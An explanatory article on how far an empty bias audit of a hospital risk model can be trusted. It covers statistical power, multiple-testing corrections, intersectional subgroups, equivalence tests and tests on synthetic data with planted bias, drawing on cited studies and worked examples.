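# Can an Empty Bias Audit of a Health AI Model Be Trusted?

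## What a bias audit checks and what an empty result can mean

A bias audit of a health AI model checks whether the model's errors, scores or decisions differ between groups of patients. Hospitals audit software they have bought or built, developers audit their own products, and outside researchers audit models already in use. The audited model is usually a risk model, a program that uses a patient's record to compute the probability of an event such as death in hospital, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or an unplanned return after discharge. An audit that flags no group of patients has an empty result. How much an empty result should reassure a hospital depends partly on statistics and partly on what happens to patients after the model scores them.

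Predictive AI models and bias audits of them are common in US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. Of these hospitals, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had evaluated all or most of them, up from 44% a year earlier. Another 21% said they did not know. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that in 2025, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients.

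### From patient record to health outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict readmission, meaning an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge. Two days before a patient goes home, the model takes diagnoses, laboratory values, medicines and earlier admissions from the record and computes a score of 0.34, an estimated 34% chance of readmission. The score is above the hospital's threshold of 0.30, so an alert appears on the discharge planner's screen. The planner may book an early appointment with the family doctor, arrange home nurse visits, or do nothing because the nurses have no free slots that week. A month later, the patient may or may not be well at home.

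*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which presents an audit procedure tested on synthetic patients, describes real readmission models as working in much this way. The hospital's database holds the scores, the alerts and whether each patient came back, and an auditor usually compares these across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common way to assess fairness in health care. The planner's response to the alert may be recorded in another system or not at all. Finding out whether that response improved the patient's health takes a separate study.

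### The measures

The table gives invented counts for two groups of patients at this hospital.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 |
| Came back within 30 days | 200 | 100 |
| – flagged by the model | 160 | 65 |
| – not flagged (missed cases) | 40 | 35 |
| Did not come back | 800 | 400 |
| – flagged by the model (false alarms) | 80 | 48 |
| Returns predicted, adding up all scores | 200 | 80 |

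Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. With readmission as the condition, it is 160 out of 200 in group A (80%) and 65 out of 100 in group B (65%). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags all the same: 80 out of 800 in group A (10%) and 48 out of 400 in group B (12%). The equalized-odds difference is the larger of the two gaps between the groups:

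max(|80% − 65%|, |10% − 12%|) = 15 percentage points.

Roy and colleagues point out that only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity. Its precision in group B therefore depends on the 100 who came back, not on all 500.

Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurs. In group A the scores add up to 200 expected returns, and 200 patients returned. In group B they add up to 80, but 100 patients returned, so the model underestimates risk in that group by an average of four percentage points. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses the same quantity, the average of outcome minus predicted risk within a group, as its basic measure of miscalibration. Matching totals are a fairly weak test because scores that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest can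 cancel out, so auditors also compare predictions with outcomes within narrow bands of risk.

A missed case is a patient who has the condition but whom the model does not flag. The table has 75 missed cases. These are the model's errors about individual patients, and they exist whether or not anyone audits the model. A missed disparity is a real difference between groups that the audit fails to flag. If the auditor reviewed these figures and reported nothing, the 15-point gap in sensitivity would be a missed disparity, which is the audit's error about a whole group.

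### The stages of an audit

The auditor first has to decide which patients to compare. Most audits start from subgroups, which the auditor defines in advance by one attribute, such as sex or type of insurance, or by several together (an intersectional subgroup). Alternatively, an algorithm can search the data for a bias cluster, which is a set of similar patients that nobody defined in advance and for whom the model does markedly worse or decides differently.

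Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, using a case from outside health care. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency used an algorithm to pick out students who might be receiving a grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. An earlier audit of named groups had compared students by migration background, using figures from the national statistics office. The cluster search, which did not use those figures, sorted 214,599 students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In one of the three clusters, the algorithm had rated 50% of students as high-risk, against 3% and 19% in the other two. The researchers then used the statistics office's figures to estimate that 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European migration background, against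 10% and 17% in the others. The search had found roughly the same group that the earlier audit found at a disadvantage, but the researchers needed outside data to establish who was in it.

When an audit tests named subgroups, an empty result covers only the groups on the auditor's list. A search covers more groups, but only those that can be defined by the features the auditor supplies and that meet a minimum size. The smallest minimum cluster size that Holstege and colleagues tried was 5,000 students, ten times the size of group B. The STANDING Together consensus recommendations, published in December 2024 as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, call for both methods, first comparing groups chosen beforehand and then checking all other available groups for unexpected disparities.

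The auditor next chooses a metric, which should depend on what staff do with the score. For models that predict readmission or sepsis, Roy and colleagues consider a missed case the worst error, so they would compare the groups' missed-case rates (100% minus sensitivity). For sepsis, they would also keep the alarm rate fixed, because nurses who get too many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones. For models that predict death in hospital, they consider calibration most important, because doctors use the probability itself when they decide on intensive care or talk with a family about the aims of treatment. Such a model may rank patients in the right order and still put one group's risk of death too high. An auditor can't simply require equality on every metric because, as Neher and Wolfson note, the main criteria generally cannot all hold at once, so a model that passes on one may fail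 on another.

The auditor then tests whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Roy and colleagues shuffle the group labels 5,000 times among patients who had the same outcome, recompute the equalized-odds difference after each shuffle, and count how often a random split gives a gap as large as the observed one. An auditor who tests many groups also needs a stricter standard for each, because otherwise a few will look badly served by luck. The stricter standard makes it easier to miss a real disparity. Cluster searches need a further safeguard because the algorithm selects clusters whose numbers look bad. Holstege and colleagues searched 80% of their data and tested the resulting clusters on the remaining 20%.

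The last stage of an audit is the report, and a bare list of flagged groups is of little use when it is empty. Roy and colleagues want auditors to print, beside each comparison, the number of patients with the condition in the smallest group and the smallest disparity the test could have detected. Anterior, a company whose software handles prior authorization (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment), applied a similar rule to its own product. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the company counted a comparison as support for the absence of a meaningful disparity only if its power, the probability of flagging a disparity of a given size when it exists, was at least 80%. It treated comparisons with lower power as inconclusive.

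### Unequal performance and unfair outcomes

A difference in performance and an unfair outcome are separate things, and either can occur without the other.

An audit can flag a gap between groups even when a model gets every patient's risk exactly right. In a hypothetical example, the model gives each patient either a 50% or a 10% risk of returning, and any patient with a risk above 30% gets an alert, whatever the group. Groups C and D have 1,000 patients each. In group C, 250 of the 500 high-risk patients return, as do 50 of the 500 at low risk, so the alerts catch 250 of the 300 who return, a sensitivity of 83%. Group D is healthier, with only 200 high-risk patients. Of these, 100 return, as do 80 of the 800 at low risk, so the alerts catch 100 of 180, or 56%, and an audit would flag a gap of 28 points.

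Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways in which groups can differ, such as how common a disease is or how it shows itself, and found that in each case even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance on every metric. More data does not remove such a gap, because it comes from the patients' differing risks. Not every gap can be dismissed for this reason, since a model that fits one group badly also produces gaps. They propose, as one check, comparing a group with the whole patient population after weighting the population to match the group's mix of risk scores. This removes the gap in the example, but it would not fully remove the gap between groups A and B in the earlier table, because the model there underestimates group B's risk.

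A model that performs equally well for two groups can also lead to unfair outcomes. Suppose the readmission model flags 80% of returning patients in both groups, with equal false alarm rates and perfect calibration. If the home nurses do not cover the district where most of group B lives, most of that group's patients will not get a visit after an alert, while patients in group A will. The audit's result would be empty, but group B would still fare worse. For this reason, Neher and Wolfson use "differential performance" only for the statistical difference, and treat unfair clinical impact as a separate question that depends on how the hospital uses the model and on whom. Pfohl and colleagues likewise judge fairness by how a policy built on the model affects patients, and add that an accurate model can still do harm.

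Treatment can also distort the audit's figures. Say 100 patients in group B each have a 40% risk of coming back if untreated, but the model puts it at 20%. The nurses distrust the scores and visit all 100 patients anyway, which halves the risk. Twenty patients come back, as the model predicted, so it looks well calibrated even though it underestimated their untreated risk by half. Neher and Wolfson deal with this by comparing scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. That estimate needs a good statistical model of either who receives treatment or how untreated patients fare.

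### Possible readings of an empty result

Roy and colleagues give three possible explanations for a clean audit: there is no disparity to find, the auditor examined the wrong features of the data, or the subgroup had too few patients for the test to detect a disparity. They point out that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. The hospital with the readmission model has five possibilities to consider if "features" includes the choice of groups and the analysis extends to the patient's health.

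1. No disparity exists. The model does equally well for the groups that the auditor compared, on the chosen metric, at this hospital and in this period. Even that does not carry over to other places. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, an audit of models that detect a heart disease, used data from a single health system and warns against taking its results as a "blanket determination of fairness" with respect to race.

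2. The group was too small. Shrink group B to 100 patients, of whom 20 come back and the model flags 13. Sensitivity is still 65% and the gap is still 15 points. But a standard test of two proportions, which gave a p-value of about 0.005 for the full group, now gives about 0.12, and the auditor flags nothing.

3. The auditor examined the wrong groups. Men and women may fare alike while the model fails patients with a particular combination of illnesses. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, searched 60,998 hospital stays for patients whom a model of sudden deterioration served badly. Of the 13 subgroups they found, nine were combinations of features, which a check of one attribute at a time would have missed.

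4. The auditor used the wrong outcome or metric. If the database records only returns to the same hospital, a patient who was readmitted across town counts as a success. The recorded return is then a proxy label, a quantity that stands in for what matters. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) uses the term "label choice bias" for models that predict such a stand-in, as when a program meant to find patients in need of extra care predicts their costs. An auditor who checks the predictions against the same stand-in will find them accurate.

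5. The harm arises after the prediction. The scores and alerts are even, but planners override the alerts more often for one group, or the service that an alert should set off does not reach it. The difference is then in the downstream outcome, meaning the care that patients get and how they fare.

Several of these can be true of the same audit. Collecting data from more patients helps only when the problem is small groups, and in that case an auditor can calculate in advance how many patients are needed.

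## Statistical theory: how large a disparity an audit can miss

Suppose a hospital audits a model on the records of 10,000 patients. One in ten has the condition the model should catch, and one in twenty belongs to a subgroup the hospital is worried about. If the condition is as common in the subgroup as elsewhere, the audit has 50 cases (patients with the condition) in the subgroup and 950 outside it. Only these 1,000 cases count in a comparison of sensitivity.

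### The minimum detectable gap

Even if the model works equally well for both groups, the sensitivities measured in an audit will differ by chance. With 50 cases, each patient whom the model happens to catch or miss moves the subgroup's figure by two percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a sensitivity s measured on n cases, its square is s(1 − s)/n, and for the difference between two separate groups the squares add up:

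standard error = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ]

An audit at the usual 5% significance level flags a gap when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference scatters around the true one, so the audit would miss a true gap of 1.96 standard errors half the time. For the audit to flag the gap 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

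The simplest version of the calculation gives both groups the same sensitivity, here 0.80:

2.8 × √[ 0.80 × 0.20 × (1/50 + 1/950) ] = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

This estimate is somewhat optimistic because a subgroup with a real gap has a sensitivity below 80%, and proportions closer to 50% vary more by chance. If the subgroup's true sensitivity is about 60%, the standard error rises from 5.8 to 7.0 percentage points, and the minimum detectable gap rises to nearly 20 points. If a model caught 80% of cases in most patients and 65% in the subgroup, this audit would miss the gap about four times in ten.

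Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 1/50 term, which reflects the subgroup's 50 cases. Even an unlimited number of additional patients from outside the subgroup would lower the detectable gap in the simple version only from 16.3 points to 15.8. Doubling the subgroup's cases to 100 would lower it to 11.8. Roy and colleagues use the smallest group's case count for both groups, which gives 22 points here. That figure is safe to report, but it is too pessimistic when the comparison group is much larger.

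A 10-point gap, 70% against 80%, would mean that the model misses three in ten cases in the subgroup and two in ten elsewhere. If the model catches exactly 80% of the other patients' cases, the audit flags the subgroup only when the model has caught 33 or fewer of its 50. With a true sensitivity of 70%, the model will catch 35 on average, so the audit usually finds nothing. Its power against this gap is about 33%. (Some tests pool the two groups when they estimate chance variation, and for these the figure is nearer 41%.)

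The audit needs about 190 cases in the subgroup to reach 80% power. At one case per ten patients, that is 1,900 people from the subgroup instead of 500. A hospital that audits more patients of every kind, rather than only more from the subgroup, needs about 34,000 in total, which could take years to collect.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent and numerous enough for a normal curve to describe chance variation. The second assumption fails in very small groups. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, tested a related procedure on simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no true difference. The procedure reported a difference in 61% of runs, about twice as often as the large-sample formula predicted. The formula matched the simulation more closely for subgroups of about 200 patients or more.

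### How far an empty result should change the hospital's mind

The value of an empty result depends on the audit's power and on how likely a gap seemed beforehand. Suppose the hospital, based on what it knows of similar models, puts the chance of a 10-point gap at 30%. For simplicity, assume that there is otherwise no gap, and that the audit flags a gap 5% of the time when there is none.

Out of 1,000 such audits, 300 would involve a real gap. At 33% power, 99 of those would flag the gap and 201 would come back empty. Of the 700 audits where there is no gap, 35 would flag one by mistake and 665 would come back empty. There would then be a real gap in 201 of the 866 empty audits, or 23%, so an empty result would lower the hospital's estimated chance of a real gap only slightly from the initial 30%. At 90% power, the audits would miss only 30 of the 300 real gaps, and the estimate after an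 empty result would fall to 30 in 695, or about 4%.

Bayes' rule puts the same reasoning in general form:

P(gap | empty) = prior × (1 − power) / [ prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-flag rate) ]

An empty result multiplies the odds of a gap by (1 − power)/(1 − false-flag rate), whatever the prior. This factor is 0.71 at 33% power and 0.11 at 90%. The audit has less power against smaller gaps. It would flag a 5-point gap only about one time in eight, so an empty result is almost no evidence against a gap of that size.

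The power in this formula has to be the power to detect a gap that would matter to patients, and the auditor has to choose that gap without looking at the result. Researchers sometimes use the gap they have just observed instead, which is circular. If the model caught 38 of the subgroup's 50 cases (76%) and 80% of the others, the observed gap would be four points and the "observed power" about 10%. Observed power is only the p-value in another form. It is about 50% when the observed gap lies exactly on the significance line and lower when the gap is smaller, so every empty result looks underpowered. Even an audit with 5,000 cases in the subgroup would have an observed power of 5% if it found a gap of exactly zero, although it would almost certainly have detected a 10-point gap.

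### Two studies that report their power

*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) presents a model that estimates pain from facial video and body signals, intended for patients who cannot describe their pain, such as newborns. On 300 test samples from adults, El Othmani and Naouali found no significant differences in error by age, sex, ethnicity or type of pain. They also reported the statistical power of the comparison for each group, which ranged from 58% for people over 70 (26 samples) to 81% for the largest groups. They warn that for groups with power below 80%, "the absence of detected disparity" does not show that there is none.

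That warning is useful, but the power figures are hard to interpret. The fairness analysis refers to an assumed effect size without stating it, so a reader can't tell whether 58% is the chance of finding a large disparity or a small one. The analysis also reports the same 81% power for a group of 124 samples and one of 187, although power to detect a fixed difference should rise with the number of samples. In addition, the 300 samples come from only 25 people. Recordings of the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of recordings from different people, and a calculation that treats them as independent overstates the power. The researchers do state the difference for their separate test on newborns, in which 120 video segments from 15 babies gave about 72% power to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy.

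Adu Bonsu's study shows how fast power runs out as groups become more specific. It compares two models that predict death in intensive care and looks for subgroups in which one performs much better than the other. The measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The study defined 158 subgroups in advance and could calculate a minimum sample size for 156 of them. Only 57 had enough patients:

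- 75% of the subgroups defined by one attribute
- 31% of those defined by two
- none of those defined by three.

No subgroup met the study's full criteria for high priority. Adu Bonsu cautions that this is not evidence that the models agree. Heart patients aged 80 and over scored highest on the study's vulnerability index, which combines the models' disagreement with the group's death rate. Their score was above the high-priority threshold, but with 581 admissions the group was too small to meet the remaining criteria.

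### Testing many groups

An auditor who runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one group even if none has a real disparity. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a 0.25% level, so the observed gap has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be flagged.

In the worked example, the correction lowers the chance of flagging a true 10-point gap from 33% to about 7%. With that lower chance, the Bayes calculation moves the hospital's belief only from 30% to 29%. The table shows the effect of adding more cases. It assumes 80% sensitivity in the comparison group, which has 950 cases throughout.

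| Cases in the subgroup | Minimum detectable gap, one test | Chance of flagging a 10-point gap, one test | Chance of flagging a 10-point gap, corrected for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 points | 19% | 3% |
| 50 | 20 points | 33% | 7% |
| 100 | 14 points | 56% | 18% |
| 190 | 10 points | 80% | 41% |
| 420 | 7 points | 97% | 80% |

Other corrections lose less power. The Holm–Bonferroni method orders the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step. It never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, but the smallest p-value still has to pass the Bonferroni threshold. The Romano–Wolf method, which Adu Bonsu uses, resamples the patients to estimate how strongly the tests depend on one another. This helps when groups overlap, as "women" and "women over 65" do, because the tests then partly repeat each other and Bonferroni overcorrects.

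An auditor can also accept a few false flags. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of fairness, so they set a looser standard for flags. When they audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend, they examined 58 groups formed from race, gender and age, and limited the expected share of false flags among all flags to 10%. Tolerating some false flags seems the better choice for health audits, since a false flag leads the hospital to investigate further, while a missed disparity leaves patients with a model that serves them badly.

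### Groups defined by several attributes

The number of groups multiplies when an auditor combines attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and four types of insurance make 160 combinations, so the 1,000 cases in the worked example average about six per combination. If the auditor also counts groups that leave some attributes open, such as uninsured women of any age, there are 449 groups.

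Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be before a test can flag it. The same calculation works for sensitivity. If a model misses 20% of cases overall, it has a 0.8% chance of missing all the cases in a group that has only three. That is above the 0.25% threshold for 20 groups, so the audit would not flag the model even if it missed all three.

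An audit that leaves out combinations of attributes can miss large disparities. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population split evenly by race (black or white) and by gender, and a model that flags only black men and white women. It flags 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of black people and 50% of white people, so an audit of each attribute alone finds no disparity, even though the model flags every black man and no black woman. The example is invented and extreme, but milder forms occur. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which standard methods for making models fair often achieved equality on single attributes but left substantial differences between intersectional groups.

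An auditor can't demand equality for every set of patients either. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. In a hospital, the missed cases form a "group" in which the model's sensitivity is zero. The researchers therefore consider only groups that a rule of limited complexity can describe, such as a combination of attributes joined by "and".

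Their main theorem concerns the computing time needed to check all such groups. They proved that this task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. Here, that problem is to find a rule that predicts the model's decisions from people's protected attributes somewhat better than guessing. If the rule "uninsured and over 75" helps to predict whom the model flags, then the model flags people in that group at a different rate from people outside it. Conversely, any large group that the model flags at a different rate provides a rule that helps with prediction. The same argument applies to sensitivity when the audit is restricted to patients who have the condition.

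Computer scientists already knew that finding such a rule can be intractable, even when the rules are simple combinations. It follows, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no algorithm can complete the audit in a reasonable time on every possible dataset. (The technical condition is polynomial time, which means that the running time does not explode as the problem grows.)

This is no obstacle for the hospital with 449 groups, because a computer can check each one. The theorem matters when there are too many groups to list. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, such as diagnoses, give about a billion full combinations. Auditors then have to rely on search methods that often work but carry no guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and found it effective. If such a search finds a group,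 the auditor can measure the disparity directly, but if it finds nothing, either no such group exists or the method may have missed it.

Kearns and colleagues consider the statistical side easier because the number of people needed grows roughly with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. This is because their definition multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. The subgroup in the worked example has 50 cases among 10,000 patients. If its sensitivity were 20 points below the overall figure, the violation would count as 0.005 × 20, or 0.1 points. They need a weighting like this because nobody can estimate rates for tiny groups accurately. But a model can therefore satisfy the definition and still serve a small group very badly.

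### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

The simplest improvement on reporting only "no significant difference" is to add a confidence interval. When the model caught 38 of the subgroup's 50 cases, the observed gap was four points, and the 95% interval ran from 16 points worse than other patients to 8 points better. This shows readers that the audit has not ruled out a serious disparity. The interval needs the same assumptions as the power calculation and has the same problem with small groups. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with ten patients, and reached 95% at about 100 patients.

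An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, and the auditor has to show that it is smaller. If there is too little data to show this, the model does not pass, whereas an ordinary test would find no disparity because it assumes there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap beyond the margin in each direction. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. If the margin is 10 points and the model caught exactly 80% of the cases outside the subgroup, the example's subgroup of 50 cases would pass only if the model caught exactly 40 of them. That happens about one time in seven even when the true sensitivities are equal. For an 80% chance of passing when they are equal,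 the audit needs about 160 cases in the subgroup.

The audit's conclusion then depends on the margin. Before seeing the data, someone has to argue why a gap of nine points would be tolerable and one of eleven would not. Otherwise the auditor can choose a margin that the model happens to meet. The choice can't be made on statistical grounds, because it depends on how much a missed case harms the patient, which is very different for sepsis and for a missed follow-up appointment.

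### Bounds that hold for all groups at once

With many groups, separate 95% intervals are not enough, because some of them will be wrong by chance. Cherian and Candès construct bounds that hold for the whole collection of groups together. Their procedure needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for a set of people whose data did not go into training:

1. Compute the disparity for every group, for example its error rate minus the overall error rate.
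2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, so that some people appear several times and others not at all (a bootstrap sample), and recompute every disparity.
3. Record the largest deviation from the original figures in any group.
4. Repeat this many times and take the value that the largest deviation exceeds in only 5% of the draws.

That value is the margin of error for every group. Because it comes from the worst group in each draw, at least one group's bound will be wrong only about 5% of the time.

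The method would be of little use in this plain form, because the smallest groups produce the largest deviations and would set the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each deviation according to group size, so larger groups get narrower bounds. They tested this on synthetic data with a model that predicts a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The groups were 1,275 overlapping intervals of one input variable, which ran from 0 to 5. They could state with 95% confidence that the predicted range contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

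A hospital could use the same method to state that no group on its list has a sensitivity more than a certain number of points below the average, which is far more informative than an empty list of flags. The guarantee assumes that the people in the audit are independent draws from the population that the model will serve, so it no longer applies if the hospital's patient population changes. It is also a large-sample result. The bounds for very small groups are so wide that they exclude almost nothing, which accurately reflects how little evidence the audit has about those groups.

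### Borrowing information for small groups

Another approach is to estimate a small group's sensitivity partly from other groups. Take a group with ten cases of which the model caught five, when the average over all groups is 80%. The raw figure suggests a gap of 30 points, but ten cases say little. A pooling model combines the two figures, with a weight that depends on how much groups usually differ and how much chance variation the small group has:

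estimate = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 80%, where w = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + chance variance)

If true sensitivities typically differ by about five points between groups, w is about 0.14 and the estimate is 76%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Empirical Bayes methods are shrinkage methods that estimate the variation between groups from the data, and Adu Bonsu uses one as a secondary analysis for small subgroups.

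Shrinkage gives better estimates on average across groups, but it assumes that the groups are similar and that there is no reason to expect any particular one to be an exception. That assumption is dangerous in a bias audit, because the auditor is looking for exceptions. If the model catches only half the cases in that group, pooling has shrunk a 30-point disparity to 4 points and produced an empty result. Auditors who pool should report the raw figures next to the pooled ones, with the uncertainty of both.

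Hospitals can also use data from patients whose true outcome they don't know. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that fills in the missing outcomes with calibrated estimates and combines these with the known ones. This could help where finding out the outcome is expensive, for instance because a doctor has to read the whole record. The method still needs some known outcomes to calibrate the estimates. If the estimates are wrong for one group in particular, the audit may be wrong about that group too.

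### Pass, fail or inconclusive

All of these methods give an auditor grounds for a third verdict. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a set of checks to run before a hospital starts to use a model, build it into the decision rule. A model passes a check if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of a threshold, fails if the whole interval lies on the other side, and gets the verdict "inconclusive" if the interval contains the threshold. In the worked example, with a margin of ten points in either direction, the subgroup could never pass. Even if the model caught exactly 40 of the 50 cases, the interval would extend 11 points each way. (This rule is stricter than the usual equivalence test, which uses the 90% interval.)

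To check for differences between groups, Bellibatlu and colleagues compare the highest and lowest AUC of any subgroup and allow a gap of up to 0.05. They tested a diabetes prediction model on 820 people from a US national health survey. The gap was 0.075, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.141, and the verdict was inconclusive, mainly because two ethnic groups had only about 49 and 75 people in the test set. On hospital records with 19,899 test encounters, the gap was 0.262, with an interval from 0.110 to 0.346, which was a clear failure. They estimate that showing a gap to be just 0.01 above the limit would take at least 3,000 patients in each subgroup.

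The rule depends on a sensible threshold and a trustworthy interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues took their thresholds from common practice, did not calibrate them against patient outcomes, and advise users to set their own. They also acknowledge that their intervals for the hospital records are too narrow, because they resampled repeat visits by one patient as if they were visits by different people. Their criteria exclude subgroups with fewer than 30 patients from the pass-or-fail decision, so a model can pass while the evidence on its smallest groups is inconclusive.

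A three-way rule also protects only the metrics the auditor applies it to. In a demonstration on synthetic patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues judged the AUC gap inconclusive but passed the model on calibration, where they allowed an average error of up to 0.10 in any subgroup. The error for the roughly 114 Asian patients in the test set was 0.097. The researchers say the difference between this error and the limit is within sampling noise, so "inconclusive" would have been the better verdict for calibration too.

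## Tests on data with planted bias

Nobody has a full list of the disparities in real patient records, so nobody can count how many an audit missed. Power calculations give the miss rate for a single comparison of named groups, but audits that search for clusters or depend on an analyst's choice of features usually have no such formula. The only direct way to measure the miss rate is to plant a bias, which means building a disparity of known size into the test data. Researchers then run the audit many times and count how often it misses the disparity. Runs without a planted disparity show how often the audit raises a false alarm.

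*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains why real data cannot replace tests on data with planted bias. To know every group that a model serves badly, researchers would have to define and check every meaningful subset of the data, which is not feasible. They can test whether an audit finds the disparities they already know about, but these may be the easier ones to find.

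The measured miss rate applies only to the kind of disparity the researchers planted. It does not show how common such disparities are among real patients, or whether real ones take the same form. Planted biases tend to be simple. For example, *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) uses the SimBA tool to generate synthetic brain scans with biases the researcher specifies. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that SimBA can plant only local changes in shape or artificial changes in brightness, while real medical images contain many biases that interact.

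### Synthetic patients with 15 social attributes

Roy and colleagues generated cohorts of 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis, stroke and readmission. Each patient has a hidden socioeconomic level whose average depends on race. Income, education and neighborhood deprivation depend on that level, and type of insurance depends on both the level and the patient's age, so the attributes are correlated.

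The audit compares patients by race, sex, age and 12 social factors such as income, housing and food security. The risk model receives none of these, but it does receive clinical measurements that correlate with them. To plant a disparity, the researchers first fix the outcomes and then inflate some of these measurements in the disadvantaged group. The model relies on the inflated values and misjudges that group's true risk, which has not changed.

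The table shows six of the 15 attributes, with averages over the 16 diseases. The gap is the largest equalized-odds difference between any two groups.

| Attribute | Cases in the smallest group | Observed gap (points) | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 39 | 50.9 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 27.4 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 18.5 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
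| Age | 30 | 11.3 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 9.5 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 3.4 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but it was significant in fewer diseases because the smallest racial group had only about nine cases. Across all 15 attributes, the size of the gap predicted fairly poorly how many diseases had a significant gap (rank correlation 0.56). The gap divided by the minimum detectable gap predicted this better (0.78).

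If the audit's report listed only significant results, age and sex would look equally free of disparity. That would be correct for sex, because Roy and colleagues planted no disparity there. For age, they conclude that the audit cannot show whether a disparity is absent or too small to detect. Their result also does not prove that the audit missed a real disparity, because the published figures are observed gaps, not true ones, and the largest observed gap among four age groups is almost never exactly zero, even if the model serves them all equally well.

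The minimum detectable gaps are questionable. Seven attributes had a gap below their own minimum and were still significant in all 16 diseases. Disability, for example, had a gap of 9.5 points and a minimum of 17. If the test needed a 17-point gap to reach 80% power, it would flag a 9.5-point gap only about a third of the time. The researchers probably calculated the minimum from the cases in one cohort, while the significance test pooled three. Three times as many cases would lower the minimum to about 10 points for disability and 19 for age. The minimum for age would still be well above the observed gap of 11.3. The calculation also considers only the smallest group's cases, although the largest gap may be between bigger groups or in the false positive rate.

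The benchmark's largest gaps were between combinations of race and insurance, where the average gap was 70.3 points. The smallest combination had about three cases, and the researchers had planned significance tests only for single attributes, so these gaps have no significance results. A report that listed only flagged groups would have left out these patients.

Roy and colleagues also measured calibration in two ways. The average error across bands of predicted risk was about 7 points, while the error in the worst band was about 34. Some of that difference must be noise, since a single band in a small group contains few patients. But the attributes also ranked differently on the two measures (a rank correlation of 0.65), so an auditor who uses only the average may focus on the wrong attribute.

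The researchers wrote both the audit and the program that generated the patients. They say that the size of the gaps comes from that program and does not estimate any disparity in a real population.

### A check that depends on the right features

When an audit flags a group, the hospital wants to know the cause. Roy and colleagues built a check that chooses between two explanations. Either the model relies on misleading features, or the recorded outcomes are wrong more often in that group. The check needs a list of proxy columns, which are input features that partly reveal group membership. It then makes two measurements:

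- It replaces the group's values in the proxy columns with values typical of a reference group, and measures how much the predictions change.
- It measures how far predictions and recorded outcomes differ in the group, compared with other patients.

The check compares both measurements with those from a matching cohort that has no planted disparity. If neither is clearly higher, the check reports "no material disparity". Otherwise it attributes the disparity to the model or to the recorded outcomes, depending on which measurement rose more.

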